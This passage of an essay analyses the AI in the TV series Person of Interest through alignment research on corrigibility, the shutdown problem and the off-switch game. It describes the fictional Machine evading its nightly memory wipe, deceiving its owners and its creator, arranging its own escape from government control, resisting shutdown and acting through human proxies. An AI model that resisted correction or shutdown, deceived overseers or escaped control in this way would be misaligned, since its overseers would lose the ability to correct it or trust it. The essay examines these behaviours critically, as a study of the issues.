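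Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that survival could be a matter of degree. On his account, what matters is the number of psychological connections between a person now and later, including intentions, beliefs and character as well as memories. He called a person *strongly connected* from one day to the next if they kept at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person does over a day. The wiped Machine lost its memories and plans but kept its abilities, its purpose and perhaps Finch's lessons. Nobody knows how to count these, so it is unclear whether the Machine was strongly connected from one day to the next.

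One of Parfit's examples comes closer to the Machine's situation. He described sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but erase the second half of that hour from memory. During that half-hour, he wrote, his relation to himself the next day was in some respects like a relation to another person. He had taken such pills, so he evidently did not regard taking them as suicide.

Most of the Machine's nightly erasures resemble a long dose of this pill, because it begins each day from the same core and loses only what it has added since. The first erasure, on 11 August 2006, was much worse. The Machine lost more than four and a half years of memories, including everything it knew about Finch, so "killing" is a more plausible word for what he did that night than for the later erasures. Still, if the Machine thinks 100,000 times faster than a person, even one day's memories could amount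 to several lifetimes.

Finch had more reason than most people to understand this. According to the wiki's chronology, he grew up in Lassiter, Iowa, with a father who was developing dementia. In 1971 he built a simple computer memory that could repeat Morse signals. In MetaFilter's recap of *Lethe*, an episode named after the river of forgetfulness in Greek myth, he promises his father a machine that will hold all his memories and be able to think. His father replies that not everything broken can be fixed. In MetaFilter's recap of *Aletheia*, Harold is packing to take his father to a care home in 1979. He calls the device more of a friend than a machine and says it will help and protect his father one day.

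Twenty-seven years later, Finch had built a machine that could think and remember, and he made it forget. Uproxx called the link with his father's decline a "gut punch". According to Eclipse Magazine, his father really died when Alzheimer's disease took the last of his memories, years before his burial. If Finch agrees, he can hardly tell Root that the Machine survived. But Finch also kept looking after his father when the man no longer understood where his son was taking him, which makes sense only if his father was still there. On that view, each nightly wipe is an injury that Finch inflicts on someone who survives it.

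According to Gizmodo, Nolan told reporters that Finch had made a life but "turned it back into a machine by preventing it from growing". This criticism does not depend on any theory of identity. If a parent stopped a child from ever learning anything new, we would think the child had suffered a terrible wrong, even if she was the same child every morning. Nolan's objection is stronger than Root's because it holds even if the nightly erasure kills no one.

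Calling the erasure a wrong assumes that the Machine is someone who can be wronged. Its capacity to grow doesn't establish this, since plants also grow and pruning a hedge does it no injustice. The Machine's plea, "How will I remember you?", is weaker evidence than it feels, though it seems to settle the matter for many viewers. The plea may have been sincere, but it was also the question most likely to stop Finch, and the Machine studies people in order to predict them and knew what had happened to his father.

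In "Zero Day", Finch says that Root calls the Machine a life, he calls it a machine, and "the truth is somewhere in the middle". That would not excuse him for erasing its memory every night, since people have duties to many creatures that are less than persons.

### Finch's defence

Finch did not think the wipe was harmless. He hesitated before installing it and regretted it at once. But in 2006, after 42 failures, he had a Machine whose workings he could not inspect and which had begun to rewrite itself for his benefit. He was about to give it to a government, along with access to everyone's communications. Destroying it, as he had destroyed the prototypes, would have been harsher than the wipe, and the Machine would then have saved nobody.

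The earlier test for Finch's restrictions weighed the harm they prevent, *p* × *e* × *H*, against the good they cost if the Machine does care, (1 − *p*) × *G*. It can also include the Machine's own interests. Let *q* be the chance that Finch can wrong the Machine at all, and *W* the size of the wrong if so. The wipe is justified when

*p* × *e* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *G* + *q* × *W*.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the Machine has hidden aims, that the wipe would prevent a tenth of the resulting harm, and that this harm is the death of all 6.5 billion people alive in 2006. The left side comes to 6.5 million lives. Even if each nightly wipe counted as the death of a person, the total of 2,450 deaths would be small by comparison.

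The result changes if the wipe hardly works. If it prevents only one millionth of the harm, the left side falls to 65 lives, and a 3% chance that each midnight counts as a death is enough to outweigh it. The moral argument therefore depends largely on how well the wipe works, and the Thornhill case suggests it works poorly. The Machine used a bank account and typists to get around the wipe, even though its aims were far gentler than those of the version Finch feared.

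Root takes a different view in "B.S.O.D.", in an exchange quoted by Doux Reviews. She tells Finch that he built something intellectually and morally better than people and was not comfortable with it. "How could anyone be?" he asks. She says that she is, because it is a reflection of him. Finch's question is fair, because Root had watched the Machine save people for years, whereas in 2006 he would have been risking everyone's future on his own qualities as a parent.

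Finch's reasoning is weaker where Ingram challenged it, because he compared a Machine that grows with one that does not and did not consider the AI that someone else might build. In 2015, with Samaritan hunting his team, he wonders whether the Machine could have defended itself better if it had kept its memories. Nobody can be sure, since the hard reset of 2013 may have ended the wipe almost a year before Samaritan came online. But by then the Machine had lost nearly seven years of experience, despite Ingram's timely warning.

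Finch also overlooked a milder way to get much the same protection. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argue that there is a moderately strong conflict between safety and welfare. Many safety measures constrain, watch or alter a system in ways that would raise serious ethical questions if done to a human or an animal. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both aims and preparing for cases where none exists.

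Finch probably had an alternative to destroying the Machine's memories. He could have copied them every night to a store that the Machine could not reach, planning to return them if he ever came to trust it. The Machine would have started each day just as ignorant, but its memories would have been preserved. Finch would have had to guard the store, and an AI that knew about it might have tried to break in. That would have been a real burden, though a modest one for a billionaire who was already hiding a supercomputer.

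Anthropic made roughly this kind of promise in *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025). It said it would keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The promise covers the weights, which correspond to the core code that Finch's Machine kept through each nightly erasure, but not what the models learned in their conversations.

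## Sealing the Machine, and who can still correct it

Finch regretted the nightly wipe as soon as he installed it, but he could not easily remove it once the Machine left his office in July 2009, because he had sealed the system against remote access before handing it over. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, only hardware work or a cyber-attack could open its code to changes. The Machine also maintained and patched itself, so nobody needed to open it for routine maintenance.

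Sealing the Machine included keeping its location secret. During the first two seasons, Finch says he does not know where the government put it. It was at the Hanford Nuclear Reservation in Washington State, which once made plutonium. In MetaFilter's *God Mode*, Lawrence Szilard, the engineer in charge of reassembling the Machine, explains that the government had him construct a building in plain sight, using the plans for a nuclear storage facility, with enough power for 50,000 people.

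When Reese needs to find the Machine, he concludes that it cannot tell anyone where it is. It gives him a book code instead, which leads him to a safe behind the book. The safe holds an old map with three possible sites marked on it, so the Machine answered his question without breaking the rule. The map also suggests that Finch knew more than he admitted, and Finch offers to take Root to the Machine soon after a sniper kills Szilard.

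According to Gizmodo, Nolan told reporters at Comic-Con that Finch chose to have an AI look for signs of criminal plans and then "lock it completely away". Nolan compared the Machine to the software that reads people's email to choose advertisements, which seems less threatening than a human spy. The comparison is a fair defence of the seal, because people may tolerate a machine reading their messages if no official can use it to find out what they said. But it assumes that the sealed system works properly and will continue to.

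Sealing the Machine kept out people who wanted to repair it as well as those who wanted to abuse it. The seal blocked both Control, who would have used access to hunt for anyone she chose, and Finch, who might have used it to restore the Machine's memory or change his rule about irrelevant numbers. Finch tried to delete the Contingency in 2010 and failed.

Finch suspended it, turned it back on and had it send numbers to payphones, which is hard to reconcile with a system that accepts changes only at the hardware. The most likely explanation is that Ingram's back door was a small gap in the seal that let an Admin adjust the output but not the code behind it. If so, Finch made his only corrections between 2009 and 2013 through a back door he had opposed.

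### The virus and the phone call

Finch had left himself another way to access the Machine in an emergency. If it crashed badly enough to need a hard reset, it would call a payphone in New York and ask, "Can you hear me?" Whoever answered would have full administrator access for 24 hours. Root calls this God Mode, and it amounts to the remote access that Finch said did not exist.

Decima set out to trigger the call. Its virus, which Kara Stanton had loaded onto a Defense Department network that winter, flooded the Machine with false data to force the reset. Numbers began to arrive too late, and according to the wiki, the delays led to four deaths. Nolan told The TV Addict in May 2013 that Decima had altered code from a laptop that Stanton and Reese once tried to retrieve in China. Greer tells Reese that Finch wrote the original code.

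On the night of the reset, Decima has men guarding payphones across midtown. The virus then shows that the call will go to the New York Public Library. As MetaFilter's *Zero Day* recounts, Root has threatened to kill Grace unless Finch helps her, so he takes Root to the library and they intercept the call at a junction box. Finch secretly splices the line and messages Reese to pick up another phone. At midnight, Root and Reese both answer.

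While it restarts, the Machine displays binary code that spells out the Latin question "Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?" ("Who will guard the guards themselves?"). Root and Reese fill that role for the next day.

The Machine helps both Root, who uses her access to look for it, and Reese, who is looking for Finch. It tells Reese where his attackers are by calling out positions on a clock face, and it guides Root's aim with musical tones. It doesn't reply when Reese asks a camera where Finch is, but it finds him a car when he asks for one. It also interrupts his search twice with other people's numbers, and he rescues a prisoner from a gang and then a couple from a jilted man who has come to stop their wedding with a gun. Full access evidently gives people the Machine's information and help without making it drop its own priorities.

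At the nuclear site, Root sets off a radiation alarm to clear the building and asks the Machine for the vault code. It does not answer because her 24 hours are over. She forces an engineer to open the door and finds a huge room containing a caretaker at a table and some loose wires.

Finch then explains that he knew someone would eventually attack the Machine, and that an attack would open its code to changes. So he made sure the attacker would build on a program he had written, which had a second virus hidden inside. Decima's attack delivered that virus, which taught the Machine to protect itself. Finch had realised too late that he had given the Machine to the wrong people, and the only way he could find to correct the mistake was to plant the virus and wait for an enemy to attack.

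Four people died because this repair delayed the Machine's numbers, and Finch believes that spreading the virus also contributed to the death of Jessica Arndt. He apologises to Reese for it, saying he knew that someone might get hurt but had not considered the personal consequences.

The Machine had arranged its own removal. It had phoned the caretaker, posing as Special Counsel, an official who worked for Control, and ordered him to move the hardware. Workers shipped the hardware piece by piece so that the Machine never stopped running, and it ended up spread across the American power grid.

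According to the wiki, the move took five weeks, but Root finds the vault empty about a day after the reset of 1 May. The move must therefore have begun in late March, well before the event that supposedly set the Machine free. Finch's hidden code may have started working when the virus first infected the Machine, which would fit his explanation. Otherwise, the Machine ordered its own escape while all his restrictions were still in force. The seal would not have prevented this, since it was meant only to stop people from changing the Machine.

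Shortly before the finale, Plageman told The TV Addict that the Machine was "bucking against the constraints" Finch had imposed. When Special Counsel asks for the Machine back, Finch replies that it now controls itself and will send numbers if it wants to. Several days later, a payphone rings for Finch and Reese, and the government gets a number too.

### Who should be able to answer?

In TV Fanatic's *Person of Interest Producers Tease Season Finale, Beginning of New Chapter*, Nolan called the access a "24-hour ticket to mayhem". Finch had a sensible reason for offering it. If a crash left the Machine unable to recognise its Admin, nobody could otherwise repair it. But his design relied on keeping the location of one phone secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The phone's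 location was Finch's only key, so the access was no longer secure once Decima learned which phone would ring.

Anyone in a factory may press the emergency stop button, which is reasonably safe because the button only stops the machinery. God Mode was as easy to reach, at least for someone who knew which phone to answer, but it gave that person everything the Machine knew. Finch could have let whoever answered pause the Machine or restore an earlier version of its code, and kept access to its data for himself. Even that would have carried some risk, because people can misuse a safety control, as Root did when she emptied a nuclear site with a false alarm, and because people die when the Machine stops sending numbers.

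A digital signature would have been a better safeguard. Finch would keep a secret key, and the Machine's core code would contain a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. Because the core code survives a reset, the Machine could still recognise Finch after losing its memory.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven current AI models a way to check signatures and found that they usually stopped when asked, though none did so every time. Without the check, most of the models ignored more genuine requests. The models most willing to obey genuine requests also tended to obey fake ones the researchers had planted in files. A Machine that cannot tell who is calling faces a similar choice between sometimes ignoring Finch and sometimes obeying Greer.

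A signature proves only that the signer has the key. Root could still have threatened Grace until Finch used it, and if he had died, nobody could have repaired the Machine. Splitting the key among several people can solve part of this problem. As an invented example, suppose each keyholder has a 10% chance of misusing the key and a separate 10% chance of being dead or unreachable when the Machine needs repair.

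| Who can open the Machine | Chance of misuse | Chance that nobody can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three people | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three people acting together | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of three people | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring any two of three keyholders to agree reduces both risks, so Finch did not have to choose between keeping abusers out and letting a repairer in. The figures assume that what happens to one keyholder does not affect the others, which was untrue of Northern Lights. If Finch had shared the key with Ingram and Alicia Corwin, who both knew about the project early on, he would have been the only keyholder alive by 2013 and could not have used it.

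### Corrigibility, condition by condition

Keys and locks determine who can reach the Machine, but how it responds to those people also matters. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four minimum conditions for calling an AI corrigible.

| Condition | The Machine before May 2013 | The Machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates, and preferably helps, attempts to change it or turn it off | Mostly | With Finch, but not with the government |
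| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Not from late 2012 | Not always |
| Tends to repair safety measures, or at least reports that they have broken | Partly | Very little |
| Preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it creates | Partly | No, except after the 2015 rebuild |

The best evidence that the Machine tolerated correction comes from 2006, when it objected to the wipe but let Finch install it. Its use of Thornhill's typists to save its memories is evidence against this. After its release, the government could no longer shut it down. Control ordered its deactivation when the anti-surveillance group Vigilance leaked documents about Northern Lights. Officials cut their connection and thought they had shut the Machine down, but it kept running and sent the relevant numbers elsewhere. It was far more cooperative with Finch, and in 2015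 it helped him release the virus that destroyed it.

The Machine's record on honesty is worse. It hides its invented human identity, Thornhill, from Finch for months before giving him Thornhill's number. When it impersonates Special Counsel, it deceives its owners, who are not its programmers. But in the last episode it tricks Finch himself, sending him to the wrong roof so that Reese can die in his place. The lie is kind because it saves Finch's life, but a corrigible system would have to avoid kind lies too. Finch can never be sure that the Machine is telling him the truth about a plan it thinks he would reject.

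The emergency call is a good example of the Machine reporting a fault, though Finch designed the call. Root thinks the Machine bought payphone companies to protect the line on which its Admin could reach it, and she may be right. However, the Machine worked around the nightly wipe instead of maintaining it, and it seems not to have restored any restriction that the virus removed.

Before 2013, Finch's own seal was the main obstacle to correcting the Machine, so it would be unfair to blame the Machine for it. Afterwards, the Machine hid in the power grid, where even Finch could not find it at first. The copy that survived the war with Samaritan restarted while Finch was in Italy and took its instructions from a recording left by the original. It may still accept Finch's corrections, but it did not need him to start up.

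These scores depend on who is entitled to correct the Machine. Soares and his colleagues wrote about correction by programmers, which favours Finch. If the lawful owner counts instead, the Machine fails badly from the moment it leaves Hanford. Its escape was also partly the result of a correction by its programmer, because Finch wrote the code that freed it and used that code to give up his power to make further corrections.

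Soares and colleagues also warned against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They wrote that if a toaster burns the bread, the designer should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An AI that has a reason to deceive people will look for methods its designer forgot to block. Even if it finds none, the designer has built a system that searches for ways to harm people.

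Thornhill is an example, because Finch had limited the Machine's imagination but left it with a strong reason to preserve its memories. The warning applies less to the seal, because Finch meant it mainly to constrain people, whose motives he couldn't redesign.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and his colleagues studied corrigibility through a simpler case, an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should do useful work until someone presses the button and then stop, and it should not prevent anyone from pressing the button or cause them to press it. They considered giving the AI one reward for its work if nobody presses the button and another for shutting down if somebody does.

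The difficulty is setting the reward for shutting down. Suppose the work is worth 100 points and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the button. The AI can give up 5 points' worth of work to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 60%. Its expected scores are as follows.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Try to prevent the press | Try to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
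| 40 | **82** | 89.5 | 62 |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 98 |
| 160 | **118** | 101.5 | 134 |

If the reward for having the button pressed is too low, the AI does best by preventing anyone from pressing it, perhaps by deceiving its programmers. If the reward is too high, the AI does best by provoking them to press it, perhaps by behaving dangerously. It leaves the button alone only when the rewards for the two outcomes are nearly equal. But an AI that gains and loses nothing when the button is pressed also has no particular reason to repair it. Soares and his colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

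Thornley (2024) proved three more general theorems in *The shutdown problem*. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about an agent's preferences, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and one that prefers to stop will try to get it pressed. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

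Thornley contrasted such agents with MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind that has no information about being turned off and no way to prevent it, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. The government could presumably have cut the Machine's power at Hanford, but once the Machine had moved to the grid, shutting it down also depended on what the Machine wanted.

The Machine's behavior in 2006 is harder to explain with Thornley's theorems. It could rewrite its own code and wanted to keep its memories, but it let Finch erase them. It may have cared about whether it interfered with him as well as about the result. The theorem about preventing or causing the press of the shutdown button assumes that an agent does not care whether it interferes.

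Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argued that the usual case for the difficulty of shutdown needs stronger assumptions and more evidence. An AI that values its own survival as a means to some goal may also have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that matter more to it. It might then want to continue and still stop on request, just as Thorstad's dog drops something disgusting when asked, though it would rather eat it. This is a reasonable objection, and the Machine of 2006 is a good fictional example of such an AI. But dogs sometimes disobey when they want something badly enough, and six years later the Machine was paying people to type its deleted memories back in.

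*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposed training AIs to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length. A Machine like this would rather save 50 people in a year than 40 in a year, but it would have no preference between running for one year and running for ten. It would choose at random between futures of different lengths. Thornley argued that, with some further conditions, it would never give up anything it values to change when it is shut down, and would still do useful work while running.

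To train an agent this way, its developers reward it less for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Finch's nightly wipe of the Machine's memory would have been especially helpful for the second step. The method has worked in simple AI agents.

Thornley's proposal might have prevented some of the Machine's efforts to stay alive, but the Machine would still have had a reason to keep its data from Greer, because a takeover by Decima would reduce the number of people it saved even if it ran for just as long. It would have had no reason to prevent a simple shutdown, whoever ordered it, so Finch would still have needed a lock to stop Decima from turning it off.

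### When it pays to ask a human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how to design an AI that has an incentive to keep its off switch. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to turn the robot off.

Suppose that the Machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to Finch with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

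0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

The Machine gets 0 if it turns itself off. If Finch can always tell whether the action is good, he will allow it when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20. Asking him is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The Machine has a positive reason to leave the off switch alone because it treats Finch's decision as information about what he wants.

Finch makes mistakes, however. Let *e* be the chance that he gives the wrong answer, whether the action is good or bad. He allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the value of asking is

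0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*.

Asking Finch is better than turning itself off only while *e* is less than 3/7, or about 0.43. If he decided by tossing a coin, asking him would be worth −1. In this example, the Machine is so unsure of itself that Finch needs to be only slightly better than chance to be worth consulting.

The calculation changes when the Machine is more confident that the action is good. The next table varies that probability and keeps the gains and losses the same.

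| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of asking a faultless human | Error rate below which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

When the Machine is 99% sure that it is right, asking Finch is worthwhile only if he is wrong less than one time in 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a very capable AI may come to see everyone as a toddler. Finch says the Machine's information is never wrong, and he was mistaken about the irrelevant list for years, so a Machine that reasoned this way would seldom consult him.

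Fixing *e* at one value is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, an assumption that helps Finch in an emergency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Finch's bigger difficulty is that he usually knows far less than the Machine. In the original game, the human knows how good the proposed action is, but Finch receives only a nine-digit number. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players with different information and finds that more information can make the AI defer either more or less. In the simple example above, an explanation would lower Finch's error rate and give the Machine a better reason to consult him, so the number-only rule makes him a worse supervisor.

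Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty. They imagined an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but does not know what satisfies them. It would try to find out whether stimulants or opiates work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Similarly, a Machine might be unsure who was about to commit a terrorist attack but certain that only terrorism mattered. It would accept Finch's help in identifying the attacker but ignore Ingram's complaint about the rule that other crimes don't matter.

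### Repairing the rebuilt Machine

In "SNAFU", the second episode of the final season, Finch gets the access to the Machine that he had lacked since 2009. The rebuilt Machine is running in his hideout in an abandoned subway station, on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles and 64 stolen graphics processors. It is dangerously confused, unable to recognise faces correctly and without its sense of time.

According to the wiki, the Machine sees Root's past violence and Reese's work for the CIA without understanding what came later. It starts looking for threats to itself instead of people to save. It hurts Root by overloading her hearing implant and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch has lost his Admin status, so he cannot count on the Machine to obey him.

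Finch repairs the Machine by showing it pictures of the people it helped save and explaining what the team did for each of them. He begins with Megan Tillman, a doctor from one of the first cases, and ends with the rescue of Grace from Greer. The pictures give the Machine a fixed point in time from which to reassess its memories. It then recognises Finch as Admin again and restores Reese and Root to their old roles.

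This correction is much better than the one in 2013. Finch gives the Machine information, and it changes its mind. He doesn't have to trick an enemy into delivering secret code, and nobody has to die while he waits. The correction also needs no secret phone or 24-hour pass, because he is in the room.

However, the error was factual. The Machine remembered violence accurately but had lost the dates and the context. Finch's pictures worked because it still cared about the people in them. If the damage had changed its values instead, proof that Reese had saved dozens of strangers would not have made it spare him. Finch's earlier attempts to teach it morality therefore mattered more to this repair than his seal did.

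The wrong person could also persuade the Machine. Finch showed it pictures of rescues, but Greer could have shown it pictures of Reese's killings, and both sets would have been genuine. The Machine can partly protect itself by comparing what people show it with its own records, but those records had confused it in the first place. If the pictures had failed, Finch could presumably have used the cruder remedy of cutting power to the consoles, which were in his own hideout.

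## Finch's refusal to let the Machine act on its own

Once the rebuilt Machine recognised Finch as Admin again, he had to decide how much it could do without him. An AI can act on its own in three ways. It can choose its goals, such as which deaths are worth preventing. It can choose its means, such as whether to send a message or buy a phone company. It can also act without asking permission. An AI may do some of these and not others. For example, a self-driving taxi chooses the route and doesn't ask the passenger to approve each turn, but the passenger chooses the destination.

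Finch's rules on all three changed as the story went on.

| Stage | Choosing goals | Choosing means | Acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reset of May 2013 | Forbidden | Allowed for watching and predicting | Forbidden, except for sending numbers |
| After the reset | Out of his control | Out of his control, but he can refuse to help | Out of his control |
| Rebuilt as an open system | Forbidden | Allowed for answering and helping the team | Forbidden against Samaritan |
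| Closed again | Forbidden | Allowed for watching and predicting | Forbidden, except for sending numbers |
| After Root's death | Finch sets the goal of destroying Samaritan | Almost anything | Allowed once Finch agrees |

The Machine had no body, so even after the reset it needed people to carry out many of its plans, and they could refuse.

### Acting through people

In "Aletheia" (season 3, episode 12), Control captures Root and tortures her to get access to the Machine. The Machine communicates with Root in Morse code at a pitch above 15 kilohertz, which Control is too old to hear, according to TV Tropes' *Person Of Interest S 03 E 12*. Root gets a knife, forces Control into the chair and speaks for the Machine. "I don't belong to anyone anymore," she says. "You, however, are mine." She adds that the Machine protects Control, then gives the address of the only thing Control loves and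 warns her not to pursue the Machine's agents. When Control asks what the Machine wants, Root answers, "To save you."

The Machine is claiming independence from its owners, but its goal is still close to the one Finch gave it. TV Tropes compares the scene to a "Zeroth Law Rebellion", a term from Isaac Asimov's robot stories for when a robot stops obeying people because it thinks its duty to humanity comes first. The message also tells Control not to question the Machine's judgement, which Gizmodo's *The Machine speaks on Person of Interest* called a bad sign in an all-knowing entity. The message is also a threat because it recites a private address, even if the Machine promises to guard it.

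The same reviewer couldn't tell how much of the speech came from the Machine and how much from Root. Control can't tell either, because she can't hear the code and has to trust Root to interpret it. The Machine could have phoned Control later to correct anything Root had made up, so it probably accepted Root's version.

Root has killed many people, which makes her a strange choice of spokeswoman for an AI that Finch taught to value them. Abigail Nussbaum argues in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World* that the Machine chose Root partly to reform her. Early in the third season, Root tells her doctor at a psychiatric hospital that she and the Machine are arguing about methodology, meaning whether she may treat people as disposable.

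The Machine also sends Root on missions that Finch knows little about. Some fall under its own category of "necessity", such as freeing the hacker Jason Greenfield. Others involve relevant numbers after the government closes Northern Lights. Root and Shaw steal a jet to stop a militia in Anchorage, then deal with drug dealers in Miami who have started making explosives. By the fifth season, the Machine has another team in Washington, made up of people whose numbers Finch once received.

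Greer predicts that superintelligent beings will soon watch over humanity like the Greek gods, "using human agents to meddle in our affairs", as quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*. Nolan gave io9 a similar description of his two AIs, saying that the Machine and Samaritan both manipulate small teams of loyal humans.

A ban on action means little if the Machine can get somebody else to act. Criminal law likewise holds that someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder, and that someone who tricks a courier into delivering a bomb is as guilty as if he had delivered it himself. Needing human help still limits the Machine if the helpers understand the request and can refuse. Root usually has some idea of what she is helping with, but Thornhill's typists have none, and the caretaker at Hanford thinks he is obeying a government official.

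One person's refusal is also worth little if the Machine can ask someone else. Suppose that anyone it approaches has a 90% chance of refusing to commit a murder. If it asks one person, the chance of getting a killer is 10%. If it asks 20 people who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The Machine watches millions of people and could choose the ones most likely to agree. Requiring human consent therefore protects a victim only if the Machine accepts the first refusal.

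### The rival

Arthur Claypool, a friend of Finch's from MIT, built Samaritan and hid the code in a bank vault after the government stopped his project. In "Aletheia", he and Finch reach the vault just ahead of Control's men and Vigilance, a violent group opposed to surveillance. Finch persuades him to destroy the drives so that nobody can enslave his "child". But the drives are fakes, because a bank employee working for Greer has already taken the real ones. Greer shoots her once he has them.

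Claypool says he brought Samaritan to life by making it delete itself repeatedly. Gizmodo's reviewer inferred that Finch's nightly wipe might have awakened the Machine in the same way, in which case the wipe caused what Finch hoped to prevent. The fifth season makes this unlikely, because the Machine is already pleading to keep its memories before the first wipe.

Samaritan is an open system, and Greer makes this his main selling point when he offers it to Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees Northern Lights. He says the Machine "spoke but never listened", while Samaritan listens and obeys. This is an effective pitch to an official who has spent years receiving numbers with no explanation.

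When Samaritan comes online and asks Greer for his commands, Greer replies that it should be giving commands to humanity. Samaritan soon chooses its own goals and means without asking anyone's permission. According to Nussbaum, it puts surveillance software on schoolchildren's computers, buys newspapers to get rid of troublesome journalists, and reorganises a small town's government to hide a factory that makes brain implants. Most people notice nothing, and some may be happier. Claire Mahoney, a young woman who lost her parents in a senseless accident, joins Samaritan willingly because it promises to put the world in order.

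### The congressman

A month before Samaritan comes fully online, Finch's team has a chance to stop it. In "Death Benefit" (season 3, episode 20, first broadcast on 15 April 2014), the Machine sends the number of Roger McCourt, an Illinois congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee and has spoken against government surveillance. Reese fires a few shots near him so that he will qualify for Secret Service protection, then takes an agent's place. Nobody seems to want McCourt dead. He has a mistress, but his wife knows about his affairs, and he invites any homeless person who finds him in a restaurant to join him for dinner.

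Men from Decima are following McCourt, and after a gunfight the team takes him and one of the men to an empty house. The team learns that the prisoner had orders to protect the congressman. Finch then finds two weeks of suspiciously profitable trades in McCourt's accounts. McCourt admits that Decima gave him stock tips for speeding up legislation that would let Samaritan use the government's surveillance feeds. Reese realises that McCourt is a victim after all, and that the Machine expects Finch's team to kill him.

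Finch tries to talk McCourt out of the deal, threatens to report his trading, and offers him money. McCourt refuses because he thinks the country will be safer with Samaritan. The three team members then argue about killing him, in an exchange quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit*.

Finch calls McCourt an "opportunistic and corrupt pawn" and says the team protects people. Reese asks what Finch thought the government did when the Machine gave it a terrorist's number. Shaw says she would already have shot McCourt six months earlier. She has come to like saving people, but the team could do that only by trusting the Machine, so she thinks they should trust it now. Finch says that if the Machine is asking them to commit murder, "that's a place I can't go."

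Reese takes his gun into the room where McCourt is waiting but leaves him alive. Reese distrusts the Machine and trusts Finch, as TV Tropes observes, so he defers to Finch. The police shoot Shaw in the leg as the team escapes, and Finch disappears when they get back to New York. McCourt phones Garrison and promises to get the legislation through. Garrison agrees to let Greer test Samaritan for 24 hours in New York, where it is supposed to find a terrorist. Greer tells his technician to have Samaritan find Finch.

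A critic at Doux Reviews (2014) had come to trust the Machine "profoundly" and was shocked to see it target a man for non-violent acts. The Machine sent only nine digits, not an order to kill McCourt. The number could also have meant that Finch should expose him or keep him away from Washington for a month. Root later confirms that the Machine's plan depended on McCourt's death, so Reese's guess was probably right. But Reese would have killed McCourt based on a guess, and such guesses can be wrong, as when the ISA misread the number in "4C".

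### Was Finch right to refuse?

The argument for killing McCourt is partly arithmetic. In "Deus Ex Machina" (season 3, episode 23), Finch testifies that the Machine had stopped 54 attacks and saved about 4,000 people before he handed it over, or about 74 lives per attack. If Samaritan threatened only that many people, killing McCourt would save more lives than it took, on average, as long as it had a better than one in 74 chance of stopping Samaritan. The real stakes were much higher, so a far smaller chance would have been enough.

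When the possible harm is large, however, this calculation justifies killing on almost any forecast, so a person who follows it will kill for anyone who can make a frightening prediction that she cannot check. Shaw used to do this for the government, and Samaritan's agents do it throughout the last two seasons. Decima had also attacked the Machine with a virus only a year earlier, so a forged or corrupted number was a real possibility. Finch's refusal lets people die when the forecast is true, but it protects people when the forecast is mistaken or someone has tampered with it.

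The wiki compares Finch's choice to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway train will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The bystander can predict what the train will do, but Samaritan's approval depended on what many politicians would do after McCourt's death. Unlike the person on the other track, McCourt was partly responsible because he had taken a bribe to help Samaritan, but people shouldn't kill a legislator because they fear the law he is about to pass.

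"Deus Ex Machina" also weakens the claim that McCourt's death would have stopped Samaritan. Vigilance kidnaps Finch, Control, Garrison and Greer and puts the government on trial in front of what it thinks is a worldwide audience. Greer's men interrupt the trial, and Greer reveals that he founded Vigilance, recruited its leader in 2010 and faked the broadcast. He then blows up the courthouse, and Garrison, who has seen what terrorists can do, promises Samaritan the government's feeds. Greer spent four years preparing a terrorist group as a pretext, so he could probably have found another congressman if McCourt had died.

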